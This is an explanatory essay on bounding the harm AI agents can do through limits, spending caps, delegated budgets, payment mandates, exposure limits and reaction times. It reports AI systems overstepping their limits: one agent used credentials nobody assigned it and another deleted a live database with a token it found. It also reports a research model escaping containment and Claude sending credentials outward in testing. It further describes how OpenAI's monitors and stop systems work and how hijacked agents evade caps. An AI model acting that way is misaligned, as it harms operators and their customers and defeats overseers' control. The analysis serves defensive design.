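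Stopping an agent abruptly can waste everything it has done. If it leaves no notes, the next run starts from the beginning with the same budget, and a long task may never get finished. Giving the agent an extra turn to write a summary raises the real ceiling above the stated one by however long the summary takes. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead set aside part of the ceiling for the summary. With a ceiling of 960 seconds and a reserve of 60, the agent stops working at 900 seconds and has the last 60 to write its summary. The emergency stop leaves no time for a summary, because it stops the agent at once.

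The checking program can still run past the ceiling, since a check that stops halfway gives no answer. The total running time is therefore at most the ceiling plus the time allowed for one check. In the released version, that allowance equals the ceiling, so a run with a 960-second ceiling can last 1,920 seconds. The design is called a "spend contract", but the proof covers only attempts and time. To limit dollars, a developer also needs a maximum spending rate. At $30 a minute, the agent's 16 minutes could cost $480.

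The file that sets the limits contains every number in the (R + 1) formula for the most attempts a run can make. In tests with a simple scripted worker, the number of attempts matched the predicted number in all nine cases. In two of them, the task needed more than the ten attempts allowed, and the software stopped at ten.

The proof tracks the number of repairs left and the number of attempts left. Each attempt reduces the attempts left. A repair restores them but uses up one of the repairs, which nothing can restore, so the run has to end. The argument fails if each step has its own repair allowance, because no single count then has to fall. It also fails if the software keeps its count of repairs used only in memory, because a crash and restart would set that count back to zero. The paper's software therefore reads the count from a saved log. In a test without that safeguard, the run never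 finished.

### Limits that nothing enforced

Bhardwaj and colleagues found six unenforced limits in their own work, the clearest of which was the time ceiling. All 69 of their task files contained one, and the software checked that it was valid, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards. But the software compared the ceiling with the clock only before each attempt, so one task with a 120-second ceiling ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

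When the authors fixed this, they found that most of the ceilings were far too low. Sixty-five of the 69 tasks allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one attempt. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration worker that finished in 0.4 seconds. The authors now allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus the reserve.

Another limit was supposed to stop an agent after several attempts that changed nothing. The software compared the files with a copy it had made at the start and never updated, so after one change, every later attempt counted as progress. The proof about the time reserve required the reserve to be less than half the ceiling, but the code allowed exactly half. The authors had a test for this, but they had written it to match the code, so it passed.

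They conclude from these failures that every limit needs a test that would fail if someone deleted the code enforcing it. Without one, the limit exists in name only. When they removed the fix for the time ceiling, a task with a two-second limit ran for 60 seconds, and the test failed as it should. They did the same with twelve other repairs, and eleven tests failed as expected. The twelfth didn't, because the repair covered two places in the code and the test covered only one. Such a test also needs its own time limit, since removing a safeguard may leave the program running forever instead of producing an error.

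The shop could test its refund cap the same way. In a copy of the system with no real money, it could set the cap at $1,000 and have all forty agents request a $200 refund at the same moment. The software should pay five. If the shop then removes the cap and the test still passes, the test isn't checking the cap. A customer can't remove a cloud provider's enforcement, but can set a small cap on a test project, spend past it as fast as the rate limits allow and wait for the final bill. The amount billed above the cap is one measurement of the overshoot, but the worst case could be higher because the provider's meter may be slower on another day.

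## Whether the limit covers everything the agent does

Even if the shop's refund cap passes that test, it doesn't count the gift codes. A cap limits only what it counts, so a maximum-harm figure needs a list of every route to the harm and a working limit on each.

The figure also needs an end point, and the developer has to show why a fault wouldn't last longer than the figure assumes.

### Routes around the meter

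Most caps apply to a particular key, card or account, so an agent with a second key in effect has a second budget, often one that nobody intended. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, describes an agent that made a $4,000 error in one night using credentials it should never have held. Nobody noticed until someone read the invoice the following Monday. A cap on the billing account would have covered every key that charges to it. In general, a cap covers more ways of spending the closer it is to the point of payment, but even a cap on the company's bank account doesn't cover accounts that belong to somebody else.

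A spending cap also doesn't limit anything free. If an email service charges half a cent per message, a $50 budget allows at most 10,000 messages. If the agent can send them through a free account, the budget doesn't limit how many it sends. The developer then has to limit the number of messages as well as the spending.

A cap on an agent's net spending doesn't limit its total spending if the agent also brings in money. For example, an agent that buys and resells stock might be allowed to be at most $1,000 out of pocket. It can spend the $1,000, sell the stock and spend the proceeds on more. If it buys $1,000 of stock twenty times this way, it has made $20,000 of purchases without breaking the limit. If the harm lies in the purchases, as with counterfeit goods, the cap has to count all spending and ignore income. The same problem arises when a booking agent cancels a reservation and the refund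 restores its allowance. If the proceeds go to an account outside the cap, the cap doesn't count what the agent does with them.

Work that an agent runs on other people's machines costs its operator nothing. The operator's meter doesn't record it, so the only caps in force are any that the machines' owners have set. A developer who calculates the maximum harm from the company's own bills will leave out the owners' losses, although the company may have to answer for them. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic used accounts, keys or systems that nobody had assigned to them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

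The hardest actions to limit are those an agent persuades people to take. An agent that can pay at most $200 might email the accounts department and ask it to pay a $30,000 invoice. The email counts as one message against the agent's message limit, but the $200 cap doesn't apply to the payment because an employee makes it under their own authority. A single email can therefore do as much harm as its most trusting recipient has the power to do. A rate limit on messages reduces the number of attempts, but one convincing message may be enough.

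A developer can't think of every route, so the usual answer is to close them all and open only the few the job needs. Brooker's gateway does this for software by giving the agent a single network connection to one program, so the agent can use only what that program allows. The developer then has to check that no other connection exists, which is easier than listing everything an agent might try but still isn't certain. OpenAI trains its strongest models behind several layers of isolation, but admits that a more capable model might still get through, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's safety measures. OpenAI has its own best models attack the barriers continually to find weak points, but a month without a successful attack doesn't prove that none are left. The gateway also can't stop the accounts department from paying the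 invoice, because that payment doesn't go through it.

### Budgets for agents that start other agents

An agent that starts helpers can also get around a limit by accident, if each helper arrives with a fresh allowance. Ye and Tan address this with what they call an Agent Contract, which has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I is the input the agent receives, and O is the output it must deliver. S is the set of skills it may use, including its tools. R lists the resource budgets, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5 of outside costs. T sets a start time and a duration. Φ defines success as a weighted checklist with a pass mark. Ψ lists the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as using up any one of the budgets.

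Only R and T are quantitative limits. S is a permission. In Ye and Tan's example, an agent hired to analyse data can't call a payment service, even if the service is technically within reach. Such a permission would close one of the gaps above, provided every call the agent makes goes through the software that checks the contract.

When one agent hands work to others, the conservation law behind a shared cap applies to each resource, with c for each agent's use and B for the budget of the whole system:

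c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

The lead agent sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15% of the budget, and divides the rest among its helpers either equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of their tasks, or based on what each one asks for. With 100,000 tokens and a reserve of 10,000, three helpers on equal shares get 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 12,000, its remaining 18,000 return to a common pool for the other helpers. Helpers can hire helpers of their own under the same rule, so the total budget never grows, however long the chain gets.

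That last step depends on which version of the rule the software enforces. Ye and Tan also state it as a rule about delegation, under which the budgets an agent hands down can't add up to more than its own. That rule alone would let a lead agent hand out all 100,000 tokens and then use 100,000 itself. Its helpers could do the same with theirs, so three levels of agents could use 300,000. To prevent this, the software has to subtract the tokens an agent hands down from the agent's own remaining budget. Muruaga's scheme does this by passing on only the remaining budget.

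Ye and Tan ran four experiments, all with small Gemini models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. Pairs with a contract were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while pairs without one had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. It also cut the variance by a factor of 525, which means the standard deviation fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly 73,000 tokens to 3,200. The pairs with a contract solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0% for the others, a gap small enough to be chance.

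The savings are large, but they didn't come from the token budget stopping any run. With that average and variance over 70 runs, no run under contract can have used even 30,000 tokens, well short of the 50,000 limit, because a single run that large would have pushed the variance above the published figure. The agents with a contract made half as many model calls, and each call used about a fifth as many tokens. The cap on rounds helps explain the first difference but explains the second less well. Longer conversations do use more tokens per call, since the model rereads what came before, but the agents with a contract also had prompts that showed how much budget remained, and probably wrote less because of them. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement and concede that an agent may ignore it. That hardly matters for saving money, but a maximum-harm figure can't include a saving that depends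 on the model's cooperation.

In the second experiment, the fifty-run test of the conservation law, a researcher agent, an analyst agent and a reporter agent shared 100,000 tokens. The agent that used 56,000 tokens exceeded its share by more than the entire recommended reserve, so that run stayed within the total only if the other two agents left enough of their shares unused. The quality of the reports also varied 26.7 times less with contracts, mostly because one run without a contract failed badly, and excluding that run the factor is 1.4.

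The other two experiments measured how tighter limits affect the quality of agents' work. On 50 logic puzzles, agents got 70% right under an "urgent" contract, which allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% under a "balanced" contract, which allowed 90 seconds. In 24 exercises in writing crisis announcements, contracts cut token use by 23% with no measurable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

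None of the four experiments measured harm. The agents had no money to pay out and no live data to damage, and nobody tried to trick them. They also ran inside the paper's own software, with no second key or free service to use, so the results can't show whether a contract would cover an agent that had one. The results are good evidence that budgets make costs more predictable. A developer would need different tests to show that a budget contains an agent that is trying to get out, or one that someone else has taken over.

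### The eleven-day loop

Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* opens with a $47,000 bill that has become a standard warning about agents without a shared budget. The paper cites a November 2025 article from the news site Tech Startups. According to *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Tech Startups had picked up the story from a post on the blogging site Medium. The Tech Startups article also gives the four agents roles (research, analysis, verification and summary) that don't appear in the Medium post. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack, which was using the agents to research market data.

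The accounts agree that the loop lasted eleven days, but its cost is less clear. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, an account in the company's own voice reposted by Data Party THU, reports that the bill rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth, for a total of $47,000. At the fourth week's pace, eleven days would cost about $29,000, so the $47,000 looks like the cost of the whole month, and the loop was probably responsible for only part of it. The accounts differ on whether the team watched the bill climb or learned of it from the invoice.

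This account rests on the word of one company, which spent six weeks building cost controls afterwards. ZenML reports that the company is now developing a platform to sell to others with the same problem, which gives it a reason to tell the story well. Such a loop is still easy to believe, because the agents had no limit on steps and no budget per conversation, and no part of the system decided when the work was finished. A total cap of $500 would have left room for the first week's $127 and, at the fourth week's rate of spending, would have stopped the loop in under five hours without anyone having to notice it.

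### How long the harm goes on

Without a total cap, the damage depends on how quickly somebody reacts. Exposure time is the time to notice a fault plus the time to stop the agent, and it takes the place of T in the token bucket's bound, b + rT:

actions before the stop ≤ burst + permitted rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Few companies publish their own reaction times, but OpenAI has done so for the systems on which it trains and tests its models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert after the monitoring system detects something worrying. If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The Next Web's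 *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* treats the two periods as a single half-hour, but OpenAI describes them as consecutive. After the decision to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system for stopping research jobs.

The table shows how many actions fit into each interval at two speeds, excluding any burst. The slower speed is one action a second, and the faster is 15,000 calls an hour, roughly the pace of the accounting agent in the Mandiant case.

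| Interval | Longest time under OpenAI's figures | Actions at one a second | Calls at 15,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the monitor picking up the activity to the alert | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 7,500 |
| From the alert to the decision to pause | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 7,500 |
| From the decision to the end of output | 35 seconds | 35 | 146 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 3,635 | 15,146 |

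An agent as fast as the accounting agent could run up the same $50,000 bill even if everyone responsible met their targets. OpenAI is working to shorten the 35 seconds, which is sensible for a company that fears a cyberattack, but they make up less than 1% of the total. The rest comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do. The monitor can also pause a serious case on its own, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. That removes the half-hour for the decision and leaves 1,835 actions at one a second.

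These figures are targets, and the first half-hour begins only when the monitor picks up the activity, which could be long after the activity began. For unmonitored work, the time to notice has no upper limit. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for training and testing with tools on its stronger models, and for all use of its Astra model with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web points out that the company didn't say how much of its total computing that is.

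On 20 September 2026, a research model reached the internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. TechSpot reports that the alert came within 15 minutes, half the target, and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The exposure lasted about 168 minutes, nearly three times as long as the targets allow and enough time for 10,080 actions at one per second. A developer who had calculated the maximum harm from the 15-minute alert and a shutdown that worked within 35 seconds would have underestimated it by a factor of about eleven.

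OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later, and its design deals with that kind of failure. A research job has to ask for permission each time it needs output from a model. When the monitor flags a job, Control Room marks it as stopped, and the software that runs the model refuses its next request. The 35 seconds arise because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its frontier models and is spreading to other research jobs. Customers' agents run on a separate system with its own emergency procedures, so the 35 seconds don't apply to a shop's refund agent built on an OpenAI model.

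Stopping the model also doesn't stop what it has already started. A payment order may already be with the bank, and a program the agent started on another machine can run for days without any more output from the model. In these cases, the time to stop lasts until somebody finds and ends every process the agent began, which is difficult if the agent used a route that nobody metered.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to choose a rate limit that fits the reaction time. Suppose a shop can tolerate at most 100 bad emails, allows a burst of 10 and believes it can match OpenAI's total reaction time of about an hour. Spreading the remaining 90 emails over 60 minutes and 35 seconds gives a limit of just under 1.5 a minute. If nobody is on duty for 12 hours overnight, the same 90 emails allow only one every eight minutes, and the agent may be too slow to be useful. The shop could use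 the faster limit by day and the slower one at night. If it ran forty agents, they would have to share the 100 emails, as they would share a cap, and at least one of the forty is more likely to go wrong than any particular one.

It is safer still if the agent stops unless somebody acts. The duration in Ye and Tan's contract does this, because the software checks whether the contract has expired before each action. An agent with a two-hour contract can act for two hours, plus the time its last action takes, even if the monitoring fails and the staff are asleep. If a person has to renew the contract, the exposure time is at most one contract period after the last careful check. If software renews it automatically, the exposure time again has no limit.

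## Money: when a spending cap limits the loss and when it does not

Even a limit that holds, covers every route and expires on time does not determine how much harm each unit of the resource can do. This harm is easiest to bound for money paid out. If an agent pays $200 from a prepaid balance and the payment commits its owner to nothing further, the owner loses at most $200, whether the money goes to a bad supplier or a thief. The bound is tight because an attacker could take everything the cap allows. It holds only if the payment software checks the balance before each payment. Google's software checked too slowly, and prepaid Gemini balances fell below zero.

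Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, built a small payment system that makes this check before settling each payment. It refuses any single payment above $10 and any payment that would take the day's total above $100. The tests used simulated payments and covered only one-off purchases, not subscriptions, credit or invoices paid later, which can all leave an owner owing more than the agent has paid so far.

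A spending cap matters more when the seller sets the price during the purchase. Under x402, a protocol for small automatic payments, a website answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that an agent without a spending limit pays whatever price the server returns, and proposes limits per call and per day. The paper also warns that someone who obtains a signed payment could submit it again. A payment signed for at most $50 therefore limits the loss to $50 only if it cannot be used more than once.

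### Maximums in agent payment systems

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) includes the spending cap in the permission that a user gives an agent. Version 0.2 covers purchases made while the user is away. Google has handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, which is using it and a contribution from Mastercard to write standards for payments by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

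The user first signs an open mandate, which sets limits such as the maximum amount, the allowed sellers and the dates when the agent may pay. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in a closed mandate with the exact seller and amount and signs it with its own key. The company that holds the user's payment details checks both documents before it releases anything the agent can pay with. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code, not an AI model, to do the checks. In the example that accompanies AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows a purchase of up to $200 from one shop within an hour, and the agent spends $199.

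To let an agent buy repeatedly, the user adds a budget. Each payment must then satisfy

this payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget

and the checker adds the amount to the running total after approving it.

Somebody outside the agent has to keep that total. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, but an agent under an attacker's control can ignore the rule. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft for a possible internet standard, explains that a signed permission can't enforce a shared budget by itself when several copies of the software are running. The draft proposes reserving the amount in a lasting record before the action goes ahead.

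The AP2 specification is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a single purchase in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, and it states no unit for the budget. If a user's software writes $1,000 as 100,000 cents and the checker reads the number as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000.

Mastercard gives agents tokens that stand in for a customer's card number, and it is adding signed limits to such payments through Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and plans to build into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the three linked credentials that Verifiable Intent uses. The first identifies the user's key, the second contains the user's limits, and the third contains the payment the agent has chosen. The card network can check the payment against the limits without seeing what is in the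 shopping basket. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the limits last from 24 hours to 30 days when the agent buys alone, compared with one hour in AP2's example. A longer period doesn't raise a fixed budget, but it gives a hijacked agent more time to spend all of it.

Digital wallets apply caps more directly, because the wallet software can refuse to send the money. Coinbase offers a maximum per payment and a rolling cap on the total. The developer must name a currency for the rolling cap, since amounts in different currencies can't be added together. The currency is optional for the maximum per payment, and if the developer doesn't name one, the cap counts the smallest units of whatever currency the agent pays in. A cap of one million units could then allow a payment of $1 in the digital dollar USDC. In a token that divides each bitcoin into 100 million units, the same cap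 could allow a hundredth of a bitcoin, which is worth several hundred dollars.

Dakota, another wallet provider, counts fees towards the cap, so a $100 payment with a $10 fee uses $110 of it. It also warns that caps on separate payees add up, so a cap of $10,000 a month for each of three payees allows $30,000 a month in total. For the same reason, Dakota won't add a payee to an existing mandate unless the mandate has a shared ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

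A cap on the total doesn't limit how much of it goes to the wrong people. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payout but allows only one switch, and later decides to switch the recipient of the 12. The payment system can't yet check this decision, so an attacker who controls the agent can mix original and alternative recipients. Suppose the alternative recipients can receive at most 12 units in total, the lowest cap that permits the legitimate switch. The attacker can send the 12 to its original recipient and the three 4s to the alternatives. The system accepts every payment, and all 24 units go to the wrong people.

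If the system instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect at most 16 units, made up of the payment of 12 and one of the payments of 4. No rule can do better until the system learns which recipient the payer chose, because the attacker could carry out another version that the payer approved. In batches of 16 to 64 payments based on simulated data, limiting the number of payments to alternative recipients reduced the worst-case loss by 10 to 17% compared with capping the amount.

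### Outlay and exposure

In all of these systems, the owner can lose only the money that leaves the account. In many other transactions, the owner can lose more. An agent's outlay is what it pays now, and its owner's exposure is the most the owner can come to owe or lose as a result. A spending cap limits outlay, so it limits the loss only if exposure is no larger than outlay.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* gives an example in which exposure is much larger. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The seller collects a fee and has to buy the shares at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell. Suppose an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95 as protection. This pair is called a spread, and the agent collects $1 a share more than it pays, or $100 in total. If the shares become worthless,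 the agent has to buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95. Its maximum loss is therefore (5 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent leaves out the protective put and the shares become worthless, it pays $100 each for shares it can't resell and loses (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900, about 25 times as much as with the protective put. The true figure is slightly lower, because the agent also saves the price of the protective put. With or without that put, the agent places one order for the same number of shares, based on the same view of where the price is going, and the order brings money in. A spending cap, a rate limit and a cap on order size could therefore all let the unprotected order through as easily as the protected one. A cap that counted deposits might stop it, because a broker would normally demand a larger deposit for the unprotected put.

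An uncovered call, in which the agent sells the right to buy shares it doesn't own, has no maximum loss. An agent that sells one contract for 100 shares at a strike price of $100 loses about $20,000 if the share price reaches $300 and about $90,000 if it reaches $1,000.

An attacker could cause this without telling the agent anything false. Protective options usually do expire worthless, so an article that says they reduce returns is accurate most of the time. A filter that looks for hidden instructions or invented facts would find nothing in it to remove.

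To find out how many agents could suffer such losses, the authors screened 765 GitHub repositories and found 215 that contained options-trading agents. They scored 26 systems in detail: all eight interfaces through which brokers let agents trade, both academic systems they found, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and nine smaller projects chosen for variety. They graded each system on whether software outside the model enforced 18 safeguards, and worked out the worst loss its documented functions could cause.

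Thirteen systems could reach an unlimited loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit on orders outside the model, but only four calculated the maximum loss beforehand and capped it. Four of the 13 capped the size of an order, but that did not bound the loss. Webull, a broker, had limits on order size and value in its code, but its checks for options orders never used them.

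Human approval didn't remove the problem either. Two broker products required the customer to approve every order but could still expose them to an unlimited loss, because a spread without its protective half looks like a routine order that earns a fee.

One person, with help from AI models, assigned the grades from documentation and code as they stood at one moment. The study included no attacks on running systems and found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money. The counts are therefore evidence of what these systems allow, which the worst case depends on, but not of how often it happens.

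### Loans, guarantees and contracts

More ordinary agreements can also lose the owner more than the agent spends. An agent that buys $2,000 of shares with $1,000 of its owner's money and $1,000 of borrowed money can lose the whole $2,000. If it guarantees a supplier's $50,000 loan, it pays nothing at first, but the owner could owe up to $50,000 if the supplier defaults. If it accepts a $1 trial that turns into a two-year contract at $900 a month, it has committed its owner to $21,601. The owner might contest an agreement that the agent had no authority to make, but Hua and colleagues list such disputes among the costs of using customer-service agents.

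| What the agent does | Outlay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a $200 invoice from a prepaid balance | $200 | $200 |
| Buys $2,000 of shares, half with borrowed money | $1,000 | $2,000, plus interest |
| Accepts the $1 trial | $1 | $21,601 |
| Guarantees the supplier's loan | $0 | $50,000, plus any interest |
| Sells the put spread | None (receives $100) | $400 |
| Sells the put without protection | None (receives $100) | $9,900 |
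| Sells the call without owning the shares | None (receives a fee) | No maximum |

Human traders have lost money this way. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* describes a fund that had sold uncovered natural-gas options and in 2018 told about 290 clients that an 18% jump in the gas price had wiped out their balances. The clients could also owe the broker money on top of what they had paid in. A cap on what each client paid in would not have limited that debt.

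The paper also cites a simulated attack on a share-trading agent. The attacker gave the agent false information about its own account. Its positions grew from about 21% of its capital to 647%, and its return went from a 0.91% gain to a 61% loss. At that size, a 15.5% fall in the price of everything the agent held would wipe out its capital, and any further fall would leave a debt.

### Limiting exposure instead of spending

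The remedy is to limit exposure, the most the owner could lose. Before each action, software outside the model calculates the largest loss that could result. It refuses the action if that loss has no maximum or if total exposure would exceed the limit. With a $2,000 limit, the agent could sell five of the $400 spreads, but the software would refuse a sixth, the unprotected put and any uncovered call.

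An exposure limit can't reset each day, because the obligations carry over to the next. An agent that sold five spreads a day under a daily limit of $2,000 could have $20,000 at risk after ten days. The limit has to cover all outstanding obligations, and the agent regains room only when a position closes or a contract ends.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends that brokers calculate the maximum loss, since many already work out the deposit for each position and US rules already require some checks before a trade. The calculation would cover each half of a spread as well as the whole order, because the put that the agent sells may go through before the one it buys. Taken literally, this would block the $400 spread under a $2,000 limit, since half of it can lose $9,900 alone. A broker could solve this by executing both halves together or not at all, and one of the 26 systems already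 sends each spread as a single order. Later orders need the same check, because selling the protective put afterwards leaves the agent as exposed as if it had never bought it.

It would be simpler to stop agents from selling uncovered options. According to the paper, this would remove the unlimited losses from all six broker interfaces without any change to the agents' code, and Robinhood and Alpaca already have such a rule. The maximum loss can still be large. An agent that sells the $100 put with enough cash set aside to buy the shares satisfies the rule but can lose $9,900.

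No formula can calculate how much a company could lose under a contract's terms. The company could let its agent accept only agreements that state a maximum liability or use standard terms a person has already read. The agent would send all others to a member of staff.

### Escrow and collateral

The parties can also set aside money to cover a loss before the agent starts. Hua and colleagues propose rules for this, the Agentic Risk Standard, based on escrow and collateral. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it only if the work passes a check. Collateral is money that the seller deposits in advance and forfeits if the job fails.

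The standard puts the agent's fee in escrow. If the user also has to hand over money for the agent to work with, the user can buy cover from an underwriter, a company that agrees to bear a loss in return for a premium. In the paper's example, an agent charges $2 to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The underwriter asks the user for a 20-cent premium and the agent's provider for $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the $10, the user gets the fee back and the underwriter repays the loss up to the policy limit. With a limit of at least $10, the user loses only the premium, and the underwriter loses $8.80 after keeping that and the collateral. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if the user agrees to bear the whole risk.

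Even without insurance, the user can lose at most the $10 at stake, provided the agent can't commit the user to anything else. If the agent could trade with borrowed money, it might lose $100. The underwriter pays the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller, so a policy with a $10 limit would leave the user with a $90 loss.

Escrow also protects only the fee, not the user's losses from errors in the work. Hua and colleagues class tax filing as a job in which the user can lose only the fee, though they note elsewhere that an error can lead to penalties and audits. If an error led to a $5,000 penalty, a refund of a $50 fee would still leave the user to pay the penalty.

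The standard was tested in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Simulated users bought cover when the premium was lower than the loss they expected. When the underwriter judged every risk correctly and added no margin, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. When premiums were doubled, the underwriter stayed solvent, but users covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

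The largest reductions in users' losses came from underwriters who couldn't afford the payouts. An underwriter who failed to recognise any risk charged nothing, attracted 82% of jobs and ended with a deficit of $67,483. In tests with underwriters like this, users' losses fell by up to 91%, because the simulation counted every covered loss as repaid even after the underwriter had run out of money.

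The simulation covers only money, and Hua and colleagues did not calibrate it to real failure rates. It assumes that a failed job loses exactly the amount the user handed over, so the results don't apply to borrowing or uncovered options. Simulated jobs fail independently, but copies of one model might fail together and leave the underwriter with every claim at once.

With full collateral, repayment doesn't depend on an underwriter. If the provider deposits $10 before receiving the user's $10, the money to repay the user is already there, whatever the failure rate. But the simulation assumes that only 10% of providers would deposit the full amount, while 90% would make a deposit close to zero. After a refusal, half of the simulated users went ahead without cover. Since the underwriter asks for more collateral when a job looks riskier, the riskiest jobs were the most likely to lose their protection.

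## Harms that do not grow with the resources used

Collateral can repay money that an agent loses, but it can't bring back a deleted database or make a published secret private again. The bound N × h also fails for harms like these, because either a single unit can do so much damage that h has no useful maximum, or most of the damage happens after the agent has acted, when the limit no longer counts it.

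A developer can test whether a limit bounds a particular harm by imagining the limit cut to a tenth and asking whether the worst case changes. For the refund shop, cutting the shared cap from $5,000 a day to $500 reduces the most its forty agents can pay out overnight from $10,000 to $1,000. The worst case can fall by more than the limit does. If the shop's card processor suspends accounts after thirty refunds in a night, a limit of fifty refunds leaves the shop at risk of losing a week's takings, while a limit of five removes that risk.

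For some harms, lowering the limit does not reduce the worst case unless the limit reaches zero. An agent that can sell uncovered options can expose its owner to an unlimited loss with one order. One command can destroy a database, one message can leak a secret, one post can start a panic, and one change to a folder's settings can give a stranger access for years. A developer has to check separately for each harm whether a lower limit reduces the worst case, because lowering an agent's refund cap does not protect the customer records it can read.

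### One destructive command

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses, and it used the token to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

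The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane announced on 27 April that the deleted data had been recovered, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says that the recovery took two days. The article also calls the incident a 30-hour outage, but the 30 hours in Crane's post are the time he had waited for an answer. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,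 Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of a disaster, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The data loss was therefore temporary, but a maximum-harm estimate made that Friday couldn't have assumed so, since Railway itself needed more than a day to find out whether it could recover the data.

Crane complained that Railway's interface had no confirmation step, rate limit or cooldown for destructive operations. A rate limit would have made no difference, because the agent sent only one request. A spending cap would not have prevented the deletion either, since deleting a volume costs almost nothing. A waiting period before the deletion took effect would have saved the data.

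Large deletions can happen without an AI agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund that manages $124 billion. The deletion included the fund's copies in more than one Google Cloud region, but a backup with a different company saved its data.

### One disclosure

A secret key is usually a few dozen characters long. Suppose a key is 40 bytes and the operator lets an agent send one megabyte of data a day. The agent could send 25,000 keys a day, or 2,500 if the operator cut the cap tenfold. To stop it from sending a whole key in one day, the cap would have to be under 40 bytes, which is too little for an ordinary email. Even then, the agent could send the key in parts over several days.

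Relying on the model to protect credentials isn't safe. In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach, both of which are permissions.

A cap on outgoing data limits the harm from a leak when that harm depends on the leak's size. If a customer record takes up 500 bytes, a one-megabyte cap limits a leak to 2,000 records, and a cap of a tenth of a megabyte limits it to 200. The agent could compress the records, so the developer should calculate with the smallest size they could shrink to. The harm from a leaked access key depends on what the key opens. If it opens an account with a hard spending cap, that cap still limits what the thief can spend. If it opens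 the customer database, the thief can copy all of it from outside, where the agent's data cap doesn't apply. The company can cancel the key once it notices the leak, but it can't retrieve the copies.

### A trigger

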